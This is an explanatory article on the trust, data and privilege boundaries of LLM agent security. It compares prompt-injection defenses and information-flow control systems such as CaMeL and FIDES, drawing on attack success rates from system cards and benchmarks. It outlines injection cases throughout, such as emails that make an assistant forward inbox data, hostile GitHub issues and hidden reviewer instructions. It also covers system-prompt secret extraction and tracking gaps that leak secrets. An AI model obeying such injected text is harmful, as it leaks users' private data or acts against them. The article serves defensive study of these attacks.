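# Trust, Data and Privilege Boundaries in LLM Agent Systems: How They Differ and Whether One Can Replace Another

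## Three security questions about an agent

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model also chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results. People use agents to answer email, write code, search the web and fill in forms. To be useful, an agent usually has to read material written by strangers, see its user's private material and be able to change things. Most of its security problems come from combining these three abilities in one program.

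Anyone who sets up an agent has to define three boundaries. The trust boundary determines which sources may give the agent instructions. The data boundary determines which information may reach which recipient, and for what purpose. The privilege boundary determines which actions the agent may carry out on which resources, whoever asked. Security engineers disagree about which of these to rely on, and about whether one, if good enough, makes another unnecessary. Much of the disagreement stems from how an agent turns text into action.

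### From text to action

An agent's input comes from several sources. A developer or employer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that describe the agent's job, tools and limits. The user types a request. The software then adds whatever the agent has retrieved, such as an email, a web page, a file or notes from an earlier session. Google's *Focus on Agents* says the software combines all of this into a single prompt. The model receives it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes.

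The model uses that sequence to produce either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation, with a tool name and arguments. For example, a call to send mail contains an address, a subject and a body. The model cannot send the mail itself. Ordinary software around it parses the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the sequence, which the model then uses to produce its next step. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of this software, including a prompt builder, a parser, a tool dispatcher, a memory writer and a permission gate. In agents that people install on their own machines, such as OpenClaw, all these parts run with the full privileges of the user who started the program, and nothing inside the agent limits the damage from a fault in any of them.

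Instructions are vulnerable because the model reads them in the same sequence as all its other input. Developers can mark who wrote what, and Google recommends special control tokens to set system instructions apart. But these marks are also input, and although training makes the model likely to respect them, nothing guarantees that it will. Prompt injection is text from a source without authority that the model treats as an instruction. It is "indirect" when it arrives in content the agent reads. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* traces prompt injection to the lack of separation between control and data. Databases once had a similar problem and largely solved it with parameterized queries, which keep commands and values separate. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a company that sells tests for agents, notes that language models have no equivalent.

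The tool call is a much better place for a check, because ordinary code can inspect an explicit operation and its arguments there and block the call. A reference monitor is code outside the model that checks every tool call against a policy before the call runs. Its decisions are predictable, but they can depend only on the information available to it. An address in a call does not show whether it came from the user or from a stranger's email, so the monitor can't use that distinction unless another part of the system has recorded the source.

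### Three rules for an office assistant

Take an office assistant that reads its user's mail and pages on the web, sees the user's private files, and can send mail and delete files. One rule of each kind for it might run:

1. Trust rule: only the company's system prompt and the user's own typed requests count as instructions. Text in mail, web pages and files is material to work on.
2. Data rule: figures from the salary file may go to the user and to the payroll office, for payroll work, and to nobody else.
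3. Privilege rule: the assistant may delete files in the scratch folder and nowhere else, whoever asks.

A tool call can satisfy two of these rules and break the third, because each rule covers something different. Suppose the user absent-mindedly asks the assistant to email the salary file to a supplier. The trust rule allows this because the request comes from the user. The privilege rule also allows it, because sending email is part of the assistant's job and that rule only covers deletion, but the data rule forbids it.

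The data rule covers more than email. It applies to any exfiltration, which is the movement of private data to a party not entitled to it. Google lists several other routes, including sharing a document, opening a web address that contains the secret, and putting the secret in the address of an image that then loads on the user's screen. Even an assistant that could only read the web could leak data, because requesting a page sends text out. Whether sharing is appropriate depends on its purpose as well as the recipient. In Google's example, a health history is appropriate in some exchanges but not in a restaurant booking.

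### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The distinction between permission to use information and permission to pass it on long predates language models. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated it in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, with a taxpayer who shows income records to a tax adviser but does not want the adviser to pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They called the computing version confinement, which means giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Few systems could do this in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete.

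The same paper contains the standard statement of least privilege, one of its eight design principles: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs an auditor has to examine when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, had already credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. The office assistant's privilege rule applies the principle by allowing deletion only in the one folder where tidying up requires it.

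The idea of a confused deputy comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

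The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler ran with both the customer's authority and its own, and had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

Least privilege would have partly helped at Tymshare. If the staff had limited the compiler to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived. But a customer could still have named the statistics file as the output file, and the compiler would have overwritten it because it needed write access to that file. Hardy reminds readers who want a simpler fix that this file needs protection too. Narrower permissions limit the damage to the files a program needs for its job, but the program can still be confused into misusing its access to those files.

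Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and proves the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler holds a separate token for the statistics file. The compiler uses the customer's token to write the output and its own to write the statistics.

The office assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with its user's authority while reading text from people who have none, so a stranger who cannot open the user's files can still send text to a program that can. But it is harder to tell which authority should apply to an agent's call. Each write in the compiler had a fixed purpose, and its programmers knew which authority should apply, though the system gave them no way to express it. A model uses its whole input to produce a call, and often nobody can tell afterwards which author's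 text the call came from. Separate tickets are of limited use if the same model that read the stranger's email chooses between them.

### A test for sorting incidents

When an agent does harm, the three rules can be compared by asking which of them, had it worked, would have prevented the harm on its own. If only one would have, the other two could not have replaced it in that case, but if several would have, any of them would have been enough. A rule should count only if the agent could still have done its work under it, since a ban on all tool calls would prevent every incident but also keep the agent from working.

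More than one kind of rule can prevent the same incident. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks that the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) maintains for software developers, describes an assistant that summarizes incoming mail. The plugin that gives it access to the mailbox can also send mail. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds to the attacker. A working trust rule would stop this because an incoming email has no authority to give instructions. A data rule would stop it because the attacker is not entitled to the contents of the inbox, and a privilege rule would stop it because a program that summarizes mail does not need to send any. OWASP's suggested fixes are all privilege rules: a plugin that can only read mail, a login that permits only reading, or a requirement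 that the user press "send".

The answers are slightly different when the same attack targets the office assistant, because the assistant has to send mail and would break without that power. A privilege rule could instead hold each message for the user's approval. The assistant would still work, and the rule would stop the attack if the user read each message before approving it.

In other cases, only one of the three rules could prevent the harm. Google mentions an agent that accidentally shares private data by emailing the wrong "Mike". The user gave the instruction and the agent was allowed to send mail, so only the data rule could have helped. If the user asks for more disk space and the agent mistakes signed contracts for old drafts, only the privilege rule protects the contracts, because no outsider gave an instruction and no data was sent anywhere. If a line in an email makes the agent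 wrongly report that nothing in the inbox is urgent, the agent has sent and deleted nothing, so only the trust rule could have prevented the error. NVIDIA similarly notes that misinformation is the main risk from a manipulated model with no sensitive tools.

The three questions do not cover every incident. An email may falsely state that a supplier's bank account has changed, and the assistant may repeat the claim in a summary. The assistant has followed only the user's instructions, leaked no data and stayed within its permissions.

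The test also assumes that each rule works perfectly, so it shows which rule would have been enough, but not how likely anyone is to build a version that works.

### Other ways to divide the ground

OWASP's risk list has a separate entry close to each of the three questions. For the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents. The top three entries are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which was sixth in the previous edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). They correspond to the trust, data and privilege boundaries in that order, though none of them matches exactly:

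- Prompt injection, for OWASP, is any input that alters the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, and a legitimate user can be its source. The trust boundary concerns the authority of the source.
- Sensitive information disclosure covers confidential data that gets out through any unauthorized channel. In Google's similar category this includes text that a model memorized in training, which is a problem even for a model without tools.
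- Excessive agency is a fault of design, present before anything has gone wrong. OWASP's root causes are excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, and the definition applies "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction".

So the top of the list contains a kind of attack, a kind of harm and a kind of weakness, and the mail-forwarding attack belongs under all three.

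The order of the entries is weak evidence about which boundary to rely on. Respan reports that OWASP based three quarters of the ranking on a practitioner vote and one quarter on 6,639 classified incidents. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting it so hard that few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were uncommon.

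The vocabulary is not settled. NVIDIA separates the flow of untrusted data through a system from the security of individual tools, and counts leaks among the tool risks. Zhang and colleagues use "trust boundary" for five different checks, including whether text is safe to place among trusted instructions (trust), whether an action stays inside its sandbox (privilege), and whether a web address or log line is safe to emit (data). Their usage follows threat modelling, where a trust boundary is any interface between zones of different trust. The narrower sense, a rule about who may give instructions, is the one that matters for comparing the three boundaries.

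Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of research on agent safety, divide the ground by place in the system. They distinguish five isolation boundaries, each at an interface between the agent and something else. Applied to the office assistant, the scheme looks like this:

| Boundary in the survey | What crosses it in the office assistant | Rules at stake |
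|---|---|---|
| User-agent | The user's typed requests, which rank below the system prompt | Trust |
| Agent-tool | Descriptions of the mail and file tools, and their results | Trust, privilege |
| Agent-execution | A call to send mail or delete a file, about to run | Data, privilege |
| Agent-agent | A message from a colleague's assistant | Trust, data |
| System-environment | The text of emails and web pages | Trust, data |

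Each interface in the survey has a contract that sets the admissible trust, authority, capability and state. Crossing an interface is a violation only when what crosses exceeds the contract, as when an agent treats a web page as an instruction. The three questions therefore recur at different places in the system, although none of the contract's four parts explicitly covers who may receive a piece of information.

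Jing and colleagues also sort failures differently, assigning each one to the earliest interface where a violation occurs and counting everything later as propagation. The mail-forwarding attack would go under system-environment, because that is where a stranger's text first gained authority. This method helps find where an attack came in, but it does not show which repairs would have been enough. For this attack, one sufficient repair is a check on the outgoing message, several steps after the entry point. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a failure to a single boundary takes judgment, and that the field still lacks stable abstractions for authority, trust and privilege.

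## The case for securing the instructions an agent accepts

The main attraction of relying on the trust boundary is that it can stop an attack at the first step while the agent keeps all its tools. A working trust rule would stop the mail-forwarding attack, for example, and the assistant could still search the inbox and send mail.

Many known attacks start with text that should have had no authority. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists several. In a 2025 attack, a developer asks an AI assistant to check the open issues on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and an attacker's issue gets the assistant to publish data from the developer's private projects. In a 2024 attack, a message in a public Slack channel makes Slack's AI feature leak data from a victim's private channels. Researchers at 14 universities hid instructions in their own papers,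 in invisible white text, telling AI reviewers to write only positive reviews. Limits on data and actions would not have prevented this, because a positive review leaks no data and writing reviews is the AI reviewer's normal task.

A trust rule can also prevent harms that nobody anticipated. To write data and privilege rules, developers have to know which files are sensitive and which actions are dangerous, and they have to work this out again for each application. A model that reliably ignored strangers' instructions would do so in every application that used it, including those whose developers never thought about security. Attackers benefit from scale too. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 report on the model Claude Fable 5.1 that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarizes it.

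The agent still has to use the information in text whose instructions it ignores. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kubectl-ai, an agent that manages clusters of servers. It has to read event messages to find out what is wrong with a cluster, but it must not treat anything in them as permission to change who has access. Developers have four main ways to get an agent to use such text without obeying it.

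### Ranking, marking, screening and vetting

Training can teach a model to rank instructions by their source. Developers choose an order, usually the system prompt, then the user, then anything that arrives from a tool or document. They write examples in which two sources conflict, such as a system prompt that forbids revealing a code and a user who asks for it, and train the model to follow the higher-ranked source. They want the model to do the same in conflicts it has never seen. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues credit Wallace and colleagues (2024) with formalizing this ranking and showing that training on it makes models more robust. With this training, the office assistant should follow the user's "summarize my inbox" over an email's "forward last month's messages".

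The ranking depends on the model correctly identifying the source of each piece of text. The software labels each message with a role such as system, user or tool, but Ye and colleagues (2026, cited by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues) found that models infer the source of a text from how it sounds rather than from its label. A model may therefore give some of a system prompt's authority to an email that sounds like one.

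Marking is meant to make the source of text more obvious to the model. The software puts a tag or other delimiter at each end of an email before the model sees it, and the developer explains in the system prompt that everything between the delimiters is material to work on. In a long email the delimiters may be far from the dangerous sentence, so the software can also put a special character between all the words. It can instead encode the whole email, for example in Base64, so that the text looks nothing like an ordinary instruction. The model then has to decode the text to use it, so this only suits models that decode accurately. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that Microsoft had found marking made injection harder, and that even simple XML tags can help.

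An input classifier is a separate program that reads each tool result before the agent's model acts on it and estimates how likely the text is to contain an injected instruction. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software can warn the model, remove the text or stop the task. A low threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless email, since ordinary work email is full of requests. Anthropic runs screens of this kind, which it calls probes, in many of its products. The crudest version is a list of forbidden phrases. David C advises developers to be wary of such lists because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

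Vetting happens before any model reads the text. The developer keeps a list of approved authors. Ordinary code confirms who wrote each item, for example from a login or a digital signature, and passes on only items by authors on the list. Because code makes this decision, an item's wording cannot change it. An assistant that loaded only issues by the project's own members would never have read the attacker's issue on GitHub.

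Vetting reduces an agent's usefulness more than the other methods do. An office assistant that cannot read mail from a new customer fails at part of its job. Approval also doesn't guarantee that a message is safe, since approved people forward strangers' messages and lose control of their accounts. Some attackers are legitimately on the approved list. In one GreyZone scenario, the attacker is an ordinary member of a company group chat who tries to get the agent to post a client's private contract information there. So the agent still needs one of the other methods to keep it from following instructions in approved mail.

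### How often attacks succeed now

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing tests of its abilities and safety. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people write injection attacks against leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such competition. For the test, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well from one model to another and used them in 37 scenarios. The attacks were meant to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

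Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, the success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's injection probes, so users of the finished product would face different rates.

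Results on a fixed set of attacks go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 15-attempt figure of 2.0% for Opus 5, taken from the model's own system card. In the later card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the model's figure was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed the setup so that some requests went to an older model, but found this made little difference on the benchmark, so the new attacks probably explain most of the rise.

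Anthropic's other tests let the attacker prepare. For coding and for computer use, where the agent works through a screen, Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker called Shade. It had trained Shade for coding on the test scenarios themselves, against earlier Claude models. For web browsing, testers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. The results for Fable 5.1 were:

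| Test | Attempts | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
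| Web browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

The coding and computer-use tests used the probes as safeguards. The browsing test used both the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

When a separate safety filter suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, it passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger Shade, the filter passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. This is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the more aggressive attacks and left Fable 5.1 with ones that were easier to resist. Users also get both models together, so they are exposed to the successful attacks whichever model is at fault. Some attacks on Opus 5 succeeded against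 the model itself. Overall, the stronger Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5 without probes and 18.21% with them.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a user tried to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded in August 2026. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. The two figures come from different OpenAI tests, and the direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play. The gap matters for agents because text from strangers usually reaches them indirectly. OpenAI describes a significant gain against jailbreaks for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, but jailbreaks are attempts to get a model to break its own safety rules, so the gain does not show how well the model handles an email from a stranger.

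Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model does about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released the models described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so the Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 figures already describe earlier generations.

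Companies also differ in what they measure. VentureBeat compared the cards for two earlier models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card covered a single setting, with attacks the company already knew, and gave a robustness score instead of a success rate. Readers therefore can't learn much about which model is safer by comparing one company's percentage with another's.

In GreyZone, from November 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested attacks on ten complete open-source applications, including a banking assistant, an email organizer and an online shop, with their normal interfaces and workflows. They gave four automated attack services 46 scenarios, each with a separate program to check whether a violation had occurred. In the shop, for example, the program looks for actual customer data in outgoing email, because an agent can say it has leaked data when it hasn't. The services' success rates ranged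 from 21.0% to 25.4%, and together they broke 18 of the 46 scenarios.

These rates measure how well the attack services perform, so they do not contradict the much lower figures in the system cards. Zhou and colleagues note that when a service finds nothing, the agent may have resisted the attack or the service may have missed a vulnerability. A successful attack may also result as much from loose permissions in the application as from a model that is easily misled. Still, attackers with off-the-shelf tools broke well over a third of the scenarios, which suggests that a model's good score does not guarantee that the software around it is secure.

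Many applications also use models that did not get the training that leading companies give theirs. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues put a 16-character secret in the system prompt of 363 models on OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies, with orders never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing it, and 296 did so at least once. The other 67 entries were still pending or had been dropped, so none of them counts as a pass. The attacker was always the user, so the study tests whether the system prompt outranks the user, not how models handle strangers' text. One leak is also little evidence of how often a model would leak. But a developer who picks a model from such a catalog can't assume that it ranks instructions reliably.

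### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%, the chance is 1% after 10 attempts, about 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, the chance is 32% after 10 attempts and 98% after 100.

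Real attempts are often not independent. VentureBeat reported that attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt in computer use. If attempts were independent, the cumulative success rate would have reached 79% by the eighth, but in the test it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others very hard, a difference that is lost in the average. In the extreme case where one scenario in five can always be broken and the rest never can, the success rate is 20% on the first attempt and still 20% after a thousand. The original Shade's coding results for Fable 5.1 show the same pattern. At 9.26% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would break practically all 40 scenarios, but nine of them held.

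The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. But failures can also give the attacker away, and David C recommends logging tool calls because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works.

With the thousand inboxes, the attacker gets one attempt at each agent, so at a success rate of 0.1%, one agent would fall for the email on average. If the agents react independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one falls for it, but more than a few rarely will. If they all run the same model and react in the same way, there is a 99.9% chance that none falls for it and a 0.1% chance that all thousand do. The average is the same in both cases, so a company can't tell from the success rate alone whether to prepare for occasional small losses or a rare large one.

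### Whether the risk can be removed

David C argues that the risk may never go away entirely. Parameterized queries removed the cause of SQL injection, the database version of the problem, by preventing the database engine from interpreting a value as a command. A language model cannot be fixed this way because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Ranking, marking and detection are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not have one.

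David C considers a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but they can only make attacks on a language model less likely or less damaging. The NCSC therefore mainly advises limiting what a manipulated agent can do, and some of the designs it points to keep untrusted data out of action planning. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model.

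The argument is a convincing reason not to expect a guarantee from current models, though a future design might separate instructions from data more firmly. It sets no lower limit on how often attacks succeed, so a success rate of one in a million would be consistent with it. The companies that build the models do not seem to dispute the main point. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

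A different objection is that low attack success rates often come from weak tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of the defense, although a real attacker can study a defense once its design is fixed. The paper tested each defense with attacks adapted to it, using several kinds of automated search as well as human testers, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

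Anthropic accepts much of this. In its Fable 5.1 card, it cites the study and warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, which is why it uses Shade. It had already tested its browser extension against an internal attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment, and it reported significant progress. Anthropic replies to the pessimists that real attackers have a harder time than Shade, because they usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, are more likely to be noticed with repeated attempts, and have to get past more than one layer of defense. In the browsing test, 29 of 1,100 attacks succeeded, and that fell to none once Anthropic switched on its full safeguards.

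This is a good argument that training and screening make attacks harder, which may be enough for an agent that only summarizes newsletters. It is a weaker argument for relying on the trust boundary alone. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier models, and the testers wrote the browsing attacks for Opus 4.7, so neither test shows what an attacker could do after practicing on Fable 5.1 and its safeguards. Better preparation clearly helps attackers. When Gray Swan gave Shade longer and more varied training, its success rate on the same 40 coding scenarios rose from 9% to 57%. The perfect browsing score also came partly from the classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, which checks what the agent is about to do rather than whose instructions it is following.

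## The case for controlling where information flows

A model that ignored every stranger's instructions could still leak data, for example if the user mistakenly asked the office assistant to email the salary file to a supplier. Information-flow control can stop this leak, and many that start with an injection, without relying on the model to detect them. The software labels data when the agent reads it and carries the labels over to anything the agent produces from it. Before each tool call, a reference monitor uses the labels to decide whether the call may run, since the call itself may not show where the data came from.

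### Labels and the flow rule

Each item has a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it, and an integrity label, which marks its sources as trusted or untrusted. Only people who may read all of a result's inputs may read the result, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

Denning gave this idea its standard mathematical form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice of labels has an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to". Any two labels also have a least upper bound, written ⊔, which is the mildest label at least as strict as both. If L(x) is the label of item x, the rules are:

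- L(result) = L(x) ⊔ L(y), for a result made from x and y
- x may go to destination D only if L(x) ⊑ L(D)

Sometimes neither of two labels is stricter than the other. A secret file from a trusted source is stricter than a public web page on secrecy but milder on trust, so their least upper bound is "secret and untrusted". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to agents. When labels are lists of permitted readers, the least upper bound is the set of readers who appear on both lists, and data may be sent only if every recipient is on its list.

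Suppose the user asks the office assistant to compare the company's salaries with the industry averages on a web page and to email the result to an outside recruiter. The labels would be:

| Item | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Salary file | User, payroll office | Trusted |
| Web page | Anyone | Untrusted |
| Comparison | User, payroll office | Untrusted |

The recruiter is not a permitted reader of the comparison, so the monitor blocks the email. It would also block the email if the recruiter's address had come from a line hidden in the web page, because it checks only the label and the recipient.

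If the assistant sends the comparison to the payroll office instead, the call passes the confidentiality check, and whether it can go ahead depends on the integrity policy. A developer might allow untrusted text in the body of an email but require a trusted source for the address. But if the model has read the web page before it writes the call, the page could have influenced every part of it, including the address, so the monitor has to treat the whole call as untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

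A list of permitted readers covers only part of the office assistant's data rule. The rule allows the payroll office to receive salary figures for payroll work, but a monitor that checks only the list would let the assistant send the figures there for any reason.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL handles a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

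1. The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with a step for each tool call.
2. The program fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the privileged model cannot read.
3. The quarantined model extracts an address from the email, and the program stores it in another variable.
4. A custom interpreter runs the program and keeps track of which variables came from which others. Before the program sends the reminder, the interpreter checks where the address came from. If the address is not already on a trusted list, the system can ask the user to approve it.

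An injected instruction in the email cannot add a step, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the email. It could still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The Dual LLM pattern had no defense against this, so CaMeL tags each variable with its source and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a related monitor for industrial maintenance agents. Later reruns completed far fewer. In one, *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and ran the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%).

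In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on the 21 Slack tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies, and about 15% more when neither did. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that on the banking tasks the policies blocked every attack but roughly halved the number of completed runs, to 18 of 48 with each of two models.

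The setups differ, so the reruns do not show that the original figure was wrong. But in the banking rerun, the same system completed about twice as many tasks with its policies turned off, so much of the loss in completed tasks there came from strict policies rather than from planning in advance.

Planning in advance also has drawbacks. The program has to handle a tool's output before any model has seen an example of it, so developers have to describe the format of every tool's results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats this as a modest, one-time job. Planning is harder for tasks on a computer screen, because the plan has to allow for many things that might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL for computer use wrote plans that averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

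Some requests also let the contents of a document determine what the agent does. When a banking task required the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, the planner wrote a loop that could run any tool named in the file. With policies turned off, attackers could use this loop to get around the separation between the two models.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a public variable called "rich" to true, and changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is low, the change depends on a secret, so CaMeL marks the variable as secret. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the variable stays public and the program may email its value to anyone, which reveals that the balance is high. Another gap is in the ordinary code that restarts a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked the program can reveal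 one bit about a secret, and repeated restarts could reveal the rest. These gaps weaken the guarantee, but no attack in the banking rerun got past the policies.

### FIDES: labels in the agent loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. The software labels every message, tool argument and tool result, as well as the context, meaning everything the model has read so far. Before each tool call, code outside the model checks these labels against a policy. A consequential action, such as a payment, needs a trusted context and trusted arguments. A call that sends data out needs recipients who are all allowed to read the data. Developers can require either condition or both, depending on the tool.

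A basic version of this loop soon gets stuck. If the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of the latest three emails, the model reads the emails, the context becomes untrusted, and the monitor blocks the message. FIDES instead puts the emails in a variable, asks a quarantined model to summarize them, and stores the summary in a second variable. The main model passes the second variable's name in its call to send the message, without reading the contents. The decision to send the message and the choice of recipient therefore come from a trusted context.

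Unlike CaMeL's planner, the main model in FIDES can read a variable when it needs the contents to decide what to do next. Its context then becomes untrusted, and the monitor blocks more of its later calls. As a compromise, FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no to a question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker can still make it answer wrongly, but a single yes or no cannot contain an instruction.

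Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, averaging over five runs. They compared it with a basic agent that kept no data in variables. The middle columns of the table give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column gives the number of successful injections, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
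|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack even on the basic agent, so the variables mainly help the agent complete more tasks under those checks. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent on average with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, which was better at using variables.

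The zero in the last column also depends on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were certain to cover every field the attacks came from. A company labeling its own data doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use, so its labels could miss some.

The confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent writes to one colleague when a salary is high and to another when it is low, the choice of recipient reveals whether the salary is high or low, even if both messages are harmless. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing this would be too restrictive, because the agent could hardly take any publicly visible action after reading secret data.

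Members of the same group later built Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia shows the model which labels and policies apply, so that the model can plan around them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human approval and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

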